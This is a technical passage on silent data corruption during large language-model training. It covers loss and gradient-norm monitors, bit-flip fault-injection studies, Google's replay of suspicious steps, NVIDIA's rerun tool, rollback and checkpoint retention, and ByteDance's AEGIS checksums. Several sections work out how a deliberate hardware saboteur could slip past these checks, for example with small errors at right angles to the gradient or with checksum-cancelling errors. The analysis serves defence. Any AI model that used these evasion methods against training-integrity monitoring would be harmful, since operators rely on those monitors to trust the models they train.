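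An operator that sends every defective GPU for repair also loses the chance to examine its circuits. Photographing a whole GPU could take more than three years with one microscope, but replay can sometimes narrow the search to one execution unit, as it did with the regular error pattern. If that unit occupied one hundredth of the chip, the same microscope would need about two weeks. The other units should have the same layout, so an investigator could compare the suspect unit with them without the vendor's design. The comparison would reveal a change only if it was visible and not in every unit.

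## Injected faults and what loss and gradient norm reveal

Operators cannot replay every step of a long training run, so they need a way to identify suspicious steps. They usually watch the loss and the gradient norm, because the training software computes both anyway. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison at ByteDance, these two signals flagged only 25% of the GPUs with real defects. Many faults hardly change either number. Both can also jump suddenly in healthy runs, so operators can't make the alarm very sensitive.

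### How monitors set a threshold

The simplest rule flags any increase beyond a fixed multiple. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance's ByteRobust system treats a fivefold increase in the loss or gradient norm, or any NaN, as a sign of a fault. NVIDIA's documentation for Megatron Bridge, a library for training large models, lists a check for loss spikes with a factor of ten, but the sample configuration turns that check off and looks only for NaNs.

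A monitor can also use fixed loss thresholds. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. During the largest run, a program read the recent losses every 30 minutes. If ten steps in a row all had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, the program returned the run to a checkpoint from before those steps. A nine-step spike of any height would not have triggered this. Engineers must retune such thresholds when the normal loss changes. In this run, the loss was about 0.88 at the end of the first phase, but after a change of training data it averaged 1.10 for 100 steps and was still about 1.01 after 50,000 steps.

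A threshold can instead adapt to the recent past. To count spikes, *K2-Horizon* uses the score

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}_t}$$

where $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, $m_t$ is the median of recent losses, and $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from that median. The score gives the height of a loss above its usual level, measured in typical fluctuations. Anything above 5 counts as a spike. In one example, a loss of 1.07 against a usual 0.89 scored about 15, so one typical fluctuation was about 0.012 and a score of 5 meant an increase of only 0.06. ByteRobust's fivefold rule would have required a loss of about 4.5. *ZClip* (2025) applies a similar score to the gradient norm and automatically shrinks gradients that are unusually large.

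### Missed faults and false alarms

Suppose the loss of a healthy run fluctuates according to a bell curve, and a fault raises the loss by four standard deviations for one step. The operator can choose the threshold for flagging a step.

| Alarm when the score exceeds | False alarms per 100,000 healthy steps | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 2% |
| 3 | 135 | 16% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 84% |

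Real training is worse than this because extreme values are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Over the 210,000 steps of the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run, a bell curve would give about a 6% chance of even one score above 5. The run had 83 spikes, plus another 184 in stretches that the team later discarded. Half of the 83 peaked above about 17. An operator who raised the threshold to 17 would still have had about 40 alarms and would have missed every smaller fault.

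Some of those spikes may have come from bad hardware, but they have many other possible causes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows that Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, can cause them. Adam divides each update by a running average of the gradient's recent size. If gradients stay small for a while, the average shrinks and the updates can grow until training becomes unstable. This caused seven loss spikes in a model with about 10 million parameters. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes spikes in a model with 300 billion parameters to particular combinations of data and optimiser state, and reports that they are difficult to eliminate completely. *SPAM* (2025) found irregular jumps in the gradient, along with bumps in the loss, in ordinary training of models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters.

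Meta counted six hardware faults in Llama 3's training. If six faults had each caused a spike during that first phase, they would have accounted for about one alarm in 15, so an engineer who assumed that any given spike was harmless would usually have been right.

The timing of spikes doesn't distinguish their causes well either. In *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model from the same team, most spikes came in the first 40% of training, so a late spike might have looked suspicious. In the largest K2-Horizon run, spikes continued throughout, probably because the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) stayed at its peak. The gradient norm gave little advance warning, since it was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun.

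Automatic responses can also hide a fault. The system in *Every FLOP Counts* skips the affected update, returns the data to the training set, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. K2-Horizon usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, and during one difficult stretch it restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times. Both responses are reasonable ways to save a training run, but like ByteRobust's restarts, they would leave a defective GPU in the cluster.

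The documentation for MindSpore, Huawei's training software, describes a better way to use gradient anomalies, which are a weak signal. The software counts anomalies in each device's gradients before the devices exchange them. If it finds too many within a set period, it checks that device's matrix multiplications with checksums. A false alarm therefore leads only to a short test, and no training is lost. However, the test covers only bfloat16 multiplications, and the four ByteDance GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication all gave correct answers in that format.

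### Flipping bits during training

Altenbernd and colleagues measured how visible faults are by flipping bits while training language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Their software changed an input just before a matrix-multiply instruction and restored it immediately afterwards, so only the wrong product spread through the rest of the step, as it would after a real fault.

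The first experiment flipped one bit position at a time, in about one in ten training steps. After 1,000 steps, only the five highest exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. The top three produced NaNs, and the next two raised the loss. Flipping one of the remaining exponent bits changes a number by at most a factor of 16, and the effect on the loss did not exceed the variation between healthy runs. The same was true of the sign and mantissa bits.

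They then restricted the faults to one calculation at a time, covering five in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. In most runs the gradient norm stayed at about 2. In some runs with backward-pass faults it rose to between 10<sup>2</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup>, and in a few it became infinite. ByteRobust's fivefold rule would have caught all of these increases and none of the other faults. But in every faulty run the weights drifted away from those of the healthy run, even when the loss and gradient norm both looked normal.

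If the gradient norm is infinite, the clipping factor $c/\|g\|$ becomes zero, so the whole step's gradient disappears. The optimiser still moves the weights, using only its running averages of past gradients. In a large run, one faulty GPU could therefore waste a step of work by every replica, although Altenbernd and colleagues did not test training on several GPUs.

Their detector looks at the change in the weights, since a strange gradient does harm only if the optimiser turns it into a bad update. It calculates $R_t$, the typical size of the update in whichever part of the model is changing most, and raises an alarm when

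$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change in $R$ during the early part of training, $\Delta G_t$ is the increase in the gradient norm since the previous step, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With the paper's $\alpha = 0.05$, $R$ must change by 20 times the average to raise an alarm if the norm rises by 1, but by only twice the average if the norm rises by 100. An infinite or undefined norm always raises an alarm.

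After an alarm, the software repeats the step. In the main test, faults struck about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. These are the losses after 10,000 steps.

| Model size | Healthy | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without recomputation, the faulty models finished 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind a healthy model. The detector added about 1% to the running time and raised no false alarms in the healthy runs.

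This is a good result for large, temporary faults. The test used the two most sensitive calculations and flipped bits that change a number by a factor of 65,536 or about 4 billion. It also switched the fault off during recomputation, so the second attempt was always correct. A permanent defect could produce the same error again. If the gradient norm stays level or falls, $\Delta G_t$ is zero and the threshold becomes infinite, so the detector cannot raise an alarm unless the norm is infinite or undefined. It would therefore miss a fault that changes the gradient's direction without increasing its size.

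### Small jumps with lasting effects

Xia and colleagues asked whether the faults that disturb the loss most are also the ones that do most damage. They compared each faulty run with a healthy run and recorded two numbers, the largest difference in loss at any step and the difference at the last step:

$$D_{\max} = \max_t \left(L_{\text{fault}}(t) - L_{\text{clean}}(t)\right), \qquad D_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{fault}}(T) - L_{\text{clean}}(T)$$

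A fault that raises the loss by 0.3 for one step and then fades has a $D_{\max}$ of 0.3 and a $D_{\text{final}}$ of zero. A fault that slowly raises the loss by 0.02 and never fades has a value of 0.02 for both. The second fault leaves a worse model, but the first is the one that a monitor looking for spikes will detect.

Xia and colleagues tested two models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. In 1% of training steps, they chose 100,000 numbers in the output of one component and flipped four random bits in each. In the forward pass, faults in the feed-forward layers and several other components caused large jumps that soon faded, while faults in the queries and keys caused only modest jumps but the largest final differences.

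Queries and keys are numbers that determine how much each word in a text influences the model's processing of the others. The model converts them into weights between 0 and 1, so even an enormous error in a key has a limited effect on the output. But the weights can still be wrong, and the model then learns from a step in which it used the wrong parts of the text. The pattern held when faults occurred in only 0.1% of steps and when they occurred in a different layer. In the backward pass, most components were about equally sensitive to faults.

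Their protection system, TrainSDC, has three parts:

- **Repeating the query and key calculations.** The system computes them twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- **Comparing replicas.** At selected layers, it measures how much the size of the data changes and compares each replica with the median of the others.
- **Scaling the gradients.** It multiplies the loss by 2<sup>15</sup> before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards.

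The scaling works because a bit flip is less harmful in a larger number. For example, a gradient entry of 1.5 × 2<sup>-20</sup> has a 0 in the exponent bit worth 16, so flipping that bit multiplies the entry by 65,536. After scaling, the entry is 1.5 × 2<sup>-5</sup> and the same bit is 1, so flipping it divides the entry by 65,536. The entry nearly vanishes, but losing one entry does little harm. The highest exponent bit remains 0, however, and flipping it would still produce an enormous number.

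Xia and colleagues tested the system on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, injecting 813 faults over 814 steps. The table gives the final difference in loss when each fault corrupted ten numbers.

| Protection | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | 0.0230 | none |
| Loss-spike monitor | 0.0172 | 0.0217 | about 0% |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 0.0108 | 0.0139 | 12.1% and 11.2% |
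| TrainSDC | −0.00004 | 0.000004 | 1.65% and 6.76% |

The loss-spike monitor worked poorly against these faults. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down completely. The monitor prevented the breakdown but left the loss more than 0.1 above that of the healthy run, while TrainSDC kept it within 0.001.

Altenbernd and colleagues' detector adds much more overhead here than the 1% they measured, probably because Xia and colleagues' training steps processed less text. The detector does a fixed amount of work per update, and that work takes up a larger share of a shorter step.

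Like a loss monitor, TrainSDC's comparison of replicas needs a threshold that balances missed faults against false alarms. On the Llama model, the tightest setting caught all 48 small test faults but raised an alarm on 33 of 200 healthy steps. A slightly looser one caught only 17 faults and raised three false alarms. Xia and colleagues chose a setting that caught the same 17 with no false alarms in that test and one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps in a longer test. At that rate, a run of 450,000 steps would have about 276 false alarms. This is tolerable because each false alarm requires repeating one step, whereas K2-Horizon's deepest rollback discarded more than 4,000 steps.

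The system missed more than half of the small forward-pass faults, but the final loss was still almost perfect. Scaling the gradients provided most of the benefit, and by itself reduced the Llama model's final difference from 0.0172 to 0.0003. The first two parts of the system are weaker against a deliberate fault than these results suggest, because the fingerprints still match if a GPU gives the same wrong key twice, and the median is also wrong if every replica has the fault.

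### Real defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* avoids having to choose artificial faults by using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Each machine ran the same training as a healthy one paired with it. The compiler fixed the order of the calculations, so any difference between the two came from the defective hardware.

When the experimenters copied the healthy weights to the defective machines after every step to keep errors from building up, the gradients were nearly right. On the worst machine, the error reached 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. Without the copying, the weights on the defective machines drifted steadily away from the healthy ones, but the loss curves remained practically identical.

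The weights on most faulty machines drifted away from those on a healthy machine at similar speeds, although some faulty machines made errors far more often than others. One made no errors until step 450, and then its weights began to drift quickly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* concludes that the errors mainly push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then moves the two sets of weights further apart. The distance between the weights is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

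A comparison with ordinary randomness supports this. The experimenters fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers on one set of questions and 18.7% on another. Hardware errors generally changed fewer answers. The exception was a machine on which the loss spiked near the end of training, which a loss monitor would have caught. The resulting model got every question in the first set wrong.

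### Is an invisible fault harmless?

A fault that leaves the loss normal is arguably harmless, since the loss measures how well the model predicts text. There is decent evidence for this when faults are natural and rare. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault in one step in 1,000, the final loss was 4.30, the same as in healthy runs. Tyagi and colleagues found no measurable effect on the quality of text prediction when faults struck up to 1% of steps. Across all fault rates, between 57% and 76% of their runs ended within 1% of the healthy result, about as much as healthy runs differ from each other.

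But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can get worse at something specific without much change in the average. Tyagi and colleagues tested models whose weights had drifted while the loss looked normal, and these scored below healthy models on two language tests. This is weak evidence, because the models had only 355 million parameters, barely enough for such tests. *K2-Horizon* reports a larger effect without any known fault. At one checkpoint, a model with 3.7 billion parameters had lost about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 15 on a test of mathematics, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint, and nobody has shown that hardware was responsible.

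Xia and colleagues' results also weaken the argument, because a small jump can precede lasting damage. The final differences are easy to see only in comparison with a healthy run that has the same data and starting weights, which an operator training a large model doesn't have. To that operator, a loss that is 0.02 too high throughout would look like the result of a slightly worse training recipe.

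In principle, an operator could use smaller models to predict a large model's loss curve, then look for a slow departure from it. The loss curves of four K2-Horizon models of different sizes had nearly the same shape once the team divided each by its final value. But dividing by the final value requires a finished run, and it cancels out any error that raises the whole curve by the same percentage.

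These experiments don't establish how natural faults would affect a large training run. The models trained from scratch in the bit-flip studies had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and their training was short. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, and the study of defective machines used one machine per run, so neither had many healthy replicas to dilute the errors. The fault rates were also extreme. Xia and colleagues' main test had almost one fault per step, while Google estimated one event every week or two across all of Gemini's training. The harm in these experiments was therefore probably greater than natural faults would cause in a real run.

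The choice of random faults could have the opposite effect, because random errors partly cancel, unlike errors that all go in the same direction. Random bit flips also may not represent natural faults well. Tung and colleagues criticise earlier software experiments for using hypothetical corruption patterns. The claim that invisible faults are harmless is therefore reasonable for a rare defect in one GPU, but the experiments give little reason to extend it to a deliberately designed fault.

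### Making a model worse and making it do something

A saboteur might want to make a model slightly worse or to make it behave in a particular way. The experiments bear only on the first aim. Degrading a model slowly does not require precise control, since almost any error will waste training steps if it happens often enough. The operator would lose money and time, but would have other chances to notice, for example when the finished model did badly on tests.

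Steering a model towards a chosen behaviour would require errors that push many weights in a coordinated direction, and injecting random faults doesn't test whether hardware could produce such errors. In the study of defective machines, the models that drifted were mostly as good as the healthy ones and differed from them no more than a model trained on reshuffled data. This is what one would expect if the errors were undirected, but it doesn't establish whether steering is possible.

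Loss and gradient norm would be poor alarms for steering because neither measures direction. Suppose an error is 5.1% as large as the correct gradient, as on the worst defective machine, and at right angles to it. The norm changes by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + 0.051^2} \approx 1.0013$$

which is an increase of 0.13%. With 128 replicas and only one of them faulty, the change would be smaller still. No threshold that tolerates ordinary training could detect it.

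*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), a study of distributed training with dishonest participants, found that errors within the normal variation of gradients can go unnoticed in any single step yet accumulate over many. It also found that averaging each participant's updates over time can expose these errors. An operator could try the same with GPUs by keeping a running average of each replica's gradient, taken before the gradients are combined. A replica with a small but consistent error might stand out after enough steps, unless the others had the same fault.

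## Google's replay of suspicious steps, and rollback

When the loss or the gradient norm jumps, an operator can repeat the training step and check whether the result changes. If training is deterministic, a changed result suggests a hardware fault. An unchanged result doesn't rule one out, because some faulty chips produce the same wrong result every time.

### An encryption error that cancelled out

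Google found that a core in one of its processors made a consistent error when it encrypted data with AES, a widely used encryption standard. The same core could decrypt the data correctly because the error cancelled out, but decrypting it elsewhere produced gibberish. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post on computer reliability, quotes this case from the examples of "mercurial" cores that Hochschild and colleagues published that year.

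A much simpler cipher shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct method moves each letter three places forward in the alphabet, but the faulty core moves it four. The faulty core encrypts CAT as GEX, and when it decrypts GEX by moving each letter four places back, it gets CAT again. A healthy core decrypts GEX by moving each letter three places back and gets DBU.

A test with a known answer, such as checking that CAT encrypts to FDW, would reveal the fault even when run on the faulty core. Encrypting a message twice on that core and comparing the results would not reveal it, nor would encrypting the message and then decrypting it. But replay has to rely on comparison, because nobody knows the right answer to a new training step in advance.

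Google first noticed its mercurial cores after engineers changed a low-level software library. The change was correct, but it made servers use some rare instructions more often, and a small number of servers executed them incorrectly. Undoing the change would probably have made the errors disappear but left the defective cores in service. Hochschild and colleagues reported a few such cores per several thousand machines.

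### How Gemini's replay works

The estimate of one SDC event every week or two comes from Google's *Gemini* (2023). Google's engineers made training fully deterministic so they could isolate wrong calculations by replay. They also tested idle machines and kept spares ready. Even so, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), finding a faulty machine in earlier large runs could take many hours. Training stopped during the search, and the engineers then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps.

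Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, its own AI chips, with a faster procedure:

1. A central program monitors the training metrics from all the chips.
2. If a step's metrics look suspicious, the system immediately repeats that step deterministically.
3. The system compares checksums of the intermediate results on each chip to find where the corruption began.
4. Google removes the faulty chip from the job, usually within minutes of its first errors.

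Removing a chip probably disrupts training very little, so Google can reasonably do it on fairly weak evidence. When a group of chips fails, training loses tens of seconds and then continues at about 97% of its normal speed until the group recovers.

The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays were triggered by real hardware corruption. In 100,000 steps, that would be 250 replays, with 15 real cases and 235 apparent false alarms. As with TrainSDC, a false alarm only requires repeating one step.

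Fifteen cases in 100,000 steps is one in about 6,700. Google doesn't report how long a step took, but if it took 10 seconds, there would have been about nine cases a week, far more than the earlier estimate of one every week or two. The two rates would agree only if a step took between one and a half and three minutes. A higher rate would not mean that the chips had become worse, because the newer run may have used more of them, the new system probably detects more errors, and one faulty chip can corrupt several steps before Google removes it.

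The 15 cases also leave out any corruption that did not disturb a metric. At ByteDance, loss monitoring caught 16% of the injected faults. If Google's alarms caught the same share, they would have missed about 79 other cases. Google doesn't name the metrics it uses, so its alarms may well be better. Bacon similarly reports in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* that Google's Spanner database catches silent corruption several times a week but still misses some errors.

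Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names the chips and the training software but does not mention silent data corruption.

### Which chip repeats the work

Google does not specify whether each chip repeats its own share of the step or takes over another chip's share. If each chip repeats its own work, an intermittent fault will usually produce two different checksums, but a fault that depends only on the data will produce the same wrong checksum twice, and Google would count the step as a false alarm. Many natural faults are erratic enough for replay to find them whichever chip repeats the work. A hardware Trojan triggered by particular data would act again if the same chip repeated the work, so it could be among the 235.

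A replay tool from NVIDIA, documented in *core.rerun_state_machine*, first repeats a rejected step on the same GPU. If the result is the same, it saves a checkpoint, stops the job and repeats the step on a different GPU.

| Cause of the strange result | Repeat on the same GPU | Repeat on a different GPU | Tool's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent fault | different | not needed | transient error |
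| Fault that gives the same wrong answer each time on one GPU | same | different | persistent error |
| Unusual data, no fault | same | same | correct result |
| Common fault | same | same | correct result |

The tool would catch a GPU that behaved like Google's encryption core, but it can't distinguish a common fault from unusual data. It also lets the operator accept small differences if the training software is not fully deterministic. NVIDIA's example accepts differences of up to 0.1%, and a fault that causes smaller errors would pass both comparisons.

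Replaying one step can also miss an error that happened earlier. Suppose a wrong gradient damages the weights at step 5,000, but the loss does not jump until step 5,040. Repeating step 5,040 on perfect hardware will produce the same jump, because the calculation starts from the damaged weights. NVIDIA's tool can repeat only the current step, though the company plans to extend it. Google also describes repeating only the suspicious step. ByteDance's SDCHunter starts its replay from the latest checkpoint, so it would include step 5,000 if that checkpoint was saved before the step ran.

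### Replaying steps at random

Like SDCHunter, Google's and NVIDIA's systems begin a replay only after something has looked wrong, so a deliberate fault with small enough errors would never trigger one. An operator could reduce this dependence on the alarm by also replaying some steps at random. If a fault corrupts $m$ steps and the system replays a fraction $q$ of all steps, the chance that it replays at least one corrupted step is

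$$P = 1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q = 0.1\%$ and $m = 1{,}000$, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

| Steps the fault corrupts | 0.1% of steps replayed | 0.25% replayed | 1% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Replaying 0.1% of 100,000 steps adds only 100 steps, and in the Gemini 2.5 run about 4.5% of the computed steps were already replays or rollbacks for debugging the model. Replay can detect errors of any size, provided that the comparison is exact and covers the corrupted result. A saboteur who limited the fault to ten steps would probably escape random replay, but would have to do all the damage in those steps, and the larger errors this required would be more likely to set off the ordinary alarm.

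These figures assume that a different chip repeats each piece of work and that the second chip does not have the same fault. This doesn't require a second cluster, because the existing chips can swap their shares of the step. Suppose a data-triggered fault corrupts one chip's work in each of 1,000 steps, and the chips swap work at random. If half of all the chips have the fault, half of the corrupted pieces will go to another affected chip and give the same wrong answer, so the chance of finding the fault falls from 63% to 39%. If 90% of the chips have it, the chance is 10%, and if they all have it, the chance is zero.

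The system should also decide whether to replay a step only after the step has finished. If it decided beforehand, malicious firmware might detect the decision and keep the fault inactive. The operator would therefore have to keep the weights from before each step, and a record of the step's results, until the system had decided.

In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) describe a replay unit in Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU, that repeats randomly selected operations from the chip's vector unit. The vector unit handles calculations other than matrix multiplication. The repeats run in slots that would otherwise be idle, so they do not slow training. The replay unit repeats work from the vector unit's odd-numbered parallel lanes on even-numbered ones.

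According to Jouppi and colleagues, random replay has consistently found defective chips that every other screening method missed. They do not report how many, or what share of operations the chip repeats. Their account is still good evidence for random replay because it is based on real defects in chips used in production.

Ironwood's replay would be weaker against a deliberate fault. The lanes presumably share a design, so a Trojan in it could make both give the same wrong answer. The replay unit also doesn't cover matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Ironwood checks that with a built-in self-test, which runs during manufacture, before deployment and while the chip is in service. A saboteur on the chip's design team could know the test patterns in advance.

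Meta describes random replay on whole machines, in which "shadow" machines repeat training steps at random points in the run, starting from the same checkpoint as the live ones. If a shadow machine and a live machine produce different results, training halts, engineers investigate those two, and the other machines resume training with replacements. This meets the condition that different hardware repeats the work.

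Shadow machines can provide the same protection as replaying whole steps. In a cluster of 2,000 machines, repeating the work of two randomly chosen machines in every step checks 0.1% of all the work, as does repeating one whole step in every 1,000. Both approaches have the same chance of detecting a fault on one machine. Meta lists shadow machines among the strategies it uses but reports no results from them. It warns that they require major changes to the training algorithm and increase the data moved between machines.

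### What rollback restores

After an operator finds a fault, the training steps it corrupted still affect the model. Rollback means loading a checkpoint from before the known fault and training again from there. It does not detect faults.

NVIDIA's *Resiliency* describes training software that restarts from the last checkpoint when it detects a fault. This is sensible after a crash, but after silent corruption, the last checkpoint may already be corrupted.

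For the first Gemini models, Google kept several copies of the model in the chips' memory, so that after a hardware failure it could continue training from an intact copy without loading a checkpoint from storage. The share of time that the largest job spent on useful new steps rose from 85% to 97%. But gradients are averaged across the copies, so a wrong gradient affects all of them, and an operator who recovers from crashes this way still needs older checkpoints to recover from silent corruption.

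Those checkpoints have to include one from before the corruption began. Suppose an operator saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and keeps the latest ten. A fault begins to corrupt gradients at step 41,300, and the operator discovers it at step 60,000. The oldest remaining checkpoint is from step 51,000, so all ten contain the damage. The operator must either start again from the beginning or continue with a damaged model. If the operator had also kept every tenth checkpoint permanently, the one from step 40,000 would be clean, and the operator would have to repeat 20,000 steps instead of 60,000.

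Saving checkpoints more often can make this worse. Meta describes "hyper-checkpointing", saving checkpoints at increasingly short intervals to find a faulty machine sooner and contain the spread of NaNs. If there is room for only ten checkpoints, saving one every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 reduces the span they cover from about 10,000 steps to about 1,000.

Random replay also needs old checkpoints, because it can take a long time to find a fault. If the system replays 0.1% of steps, a fault will corrupt 1,000 steps on average before a replay exposes it. If the fault corrupts one step in 100, those 1,000 steps will span about 100,000 steps of training.

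Rollback also helps only temporarily if the faulty device stays in the job. Suppose a GPU corrupts one step in 1,000, and after a loss spike at step 10,600 the operator rolls back to step 10,000. The run has a 55% chance of getting past step 10,600 without another corrupted step, so the rollback will probably seem to have worked. Over the next 10,000 steps, the GPU will corrupt about ten more, and the operator may not notice all of them.

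Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, describe a case at the AI company Adept. A training run produced a NaN, so they restarted it from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, and another NaN appeared at a different step. They made the training deterministic, but the NaN still appeared at a different step each time. A later run produced no NaN, but its loss differed slightly from before. They realised that their earlier runs might have contained unnoticed errors.

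To find the faulty machine, they ran the same deterministic job separately on every machine. One of them gave a different result within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, the training job ran for weeks without a NaN.

Elsen and colleagues recommend rolling back to a checkpoint old enough to be free of errors. They are hopeful about finding bad hardware because a device that makes undetectable errors will probably also make a detectable one. This is reasonable for natural faults, but not for a fault designed to make only small errors. They also report that errors usually appear within 1,000 seconds of testing and almost never after 10,000 seconds (under three hours). However, this can reflect only the faults they eventually found.

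A fault triggered by particular data could be even more misleading, because it may return at the same step after a rollback and lead the operator to blame the data. NVIDIA's replay tool can list steps to skip when the same part of a job has produced an abnormal result more than once at the same step. Skipping the step lets training continue but leaves the faulty GPU in the cluster.

### What checkpoints and logs offer an investigator

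If training was deterministic, an investigator can use saved checkpoints to check for errors long after the run has finished. For example, they can load the checkpoint from step 40,000, repeat the next 1,000 steps on other hardware, and compare the result with the checkpoint from step 41,000. A difference means something went wrong in between.

A match shows only that those 1,000 steps were computed correctly. If the weights were already damaged at step 40,000, correct calculations would carry the damage forward and the checkpoints would still match. The investigator therefore has to check every interval, which takes as much computing as the original training. Separate clusters can check different intervals at the same time.

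Good logs can greatly narrow the search. If an operator records which chip did which work, and a chip turns out to be faulty a year later, an investigator can look up the runs and steps that used it. The log should also include firmware versions, since an update could introduce a fault. Checksums from each chip would help investigators find the first wrong result without comparing all the data again.

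When checksums disagree, the majority may be wrong. Elsen and colleagues once found that a third of their machines had one checksum for the model's weights and the other two thirds had another. The pattern matched a network error, because the machines passed the summed gradients around a ring, and one error in transit would have given every later machine the same wrong values. Investigators could not tell from the checksums alone which group was right, but repeating the step from a saved state on different hardware could settle such a case.

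Steps that have already raised an alarm are a good place to look for a fault that all the chips share. NVIDIA's tool can keep a file of rejected results and record whether each one reappeared in a repeat. In the Gemini 2.5 example, an investigator could repeat the steps behind the 235 apparent false alarms on chips of a different design. This might expose a shared fault in the original chips, as long as its errors were larger than the normal rounding differences between the designs.

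The calculation itself would take little compute, but the investigator would need the weights from just before each of the 235 steps. If the alarms were spread randomly over the run and the operator had kept only one checkpoint per 1,000 steps, the investigator would have to repeat more than half of the run to recreate those weights. An operator who may want to do this calculation later should save the weights at the time of the alarm, at least for a sample of the alarms that replay did not explain.

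## ByteDance's checksums inside the training run

Replay can find errors only in the steps it repeats. ByteDance's training software includes checks that need less computation than replay. Each GPU tests part of its own work as the model trains, whether or not the loss looks abnormal. The system, which Lei and colleagues call AEGIS, uses sums to test matrix multiplications, a similar test for attention, and comparisons between a result and a later recomputation of it.

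ByteDance ran AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents showed up as training failures, such as an undefined loss. The other 15 would not have triggered the training software's own alarms.

### What AEGIS found and missed

At one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one every eight days. Llama 3's six interruptions come to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. If ByteDance had counted only visible failures, its figure would have been one per 12 million, so Meta's count could also be far too low. Of ByteDance's 18 incidents, 13 came in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs.

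The comparisons with recomputed results found 12 incidents. The sums, and some warnings based on them, found the other six.

Lei and colleagues also ran a training job ten times on each of eight machines that had produced silent errors before. Three had faults in matrix multiplication, three in attention, one in normalisation (a step that rescales numbers) and one in memory. AEGIS detected all eight, but no single check caught them all, and three machines set off only one check each. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because AEGIS had probably found many of these machines in the first place.

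In the memory fault, a number that the GPU saved in the forward pass had one wrong bit when the GPU read it back in the backward pass, and the error-correcting code reported no error. This is surprising because the ByteDance study of 23 defective GPUs found no silent errors from memory.

Engineers found one more faulty GPU by investigating unexpected crashes. Its error occurred outside the model's main layers, and AEGIS had no checks there. AEGIS found 18 of the 19 known incidents, or 95%. Like Meta's coverage figures, this rate includes only incidents that some method found.

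### Two routes to the same sum

To check a product $C = AB$, AEGIS computes the sum of each row of $C$ in two ways. It adds up each row directly, which gives $C\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. It also adds up each row of $B$ and multiplies $A$ by the resulting column, which gives $A(B\mathbf{1})$. The results should agree because $(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$. The second method takes little compute because it multiplies $A$ by one column instead of thousands.

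Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by that column also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU returns 20 instead of 19, the first row adds up to 42 and the check fails.

Now suppose the GPU also returns 21 instead of 22. The errors are +1 and −1, so the row still adds up to 41 and the check passes. Column sums would expose the error, because the first column would add up to 63 instead of 62. AEGIS checks both rows and columns only for the multiplications that produce weight gradients. Even then, four errors with alternating signs at the corners of a rectangle can cancel in both directions. Natural faults will rarely do this, but someone who knows which sums the operator checks could try to produce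 errors that cancel.

### Rounding noise

On a real GPU, the two sums differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. Rounding to bfloat16 can change an entry between 256 and 512 by up to 1. In a row of 4,096 such entries, the rounding errors would typically add up to about 37. An error of 20 in one entry would be too small to distinguish from rounding.

AEGIS avoids most of this noise by computing its sums before the GPU rounds its results to bfloat16. Until that point, the GPU's matrix units add up products in float32, a 32-bit format whose rounding steps are 65,536 times finer than bfloat16's. Lei and colleagues compared the two approaches by injecting errors, whose size they measured in multiples of the typical difference between the two sums in float32.

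| Size of injected error | Found with float32 sums | Found with bfloat16 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 62% |
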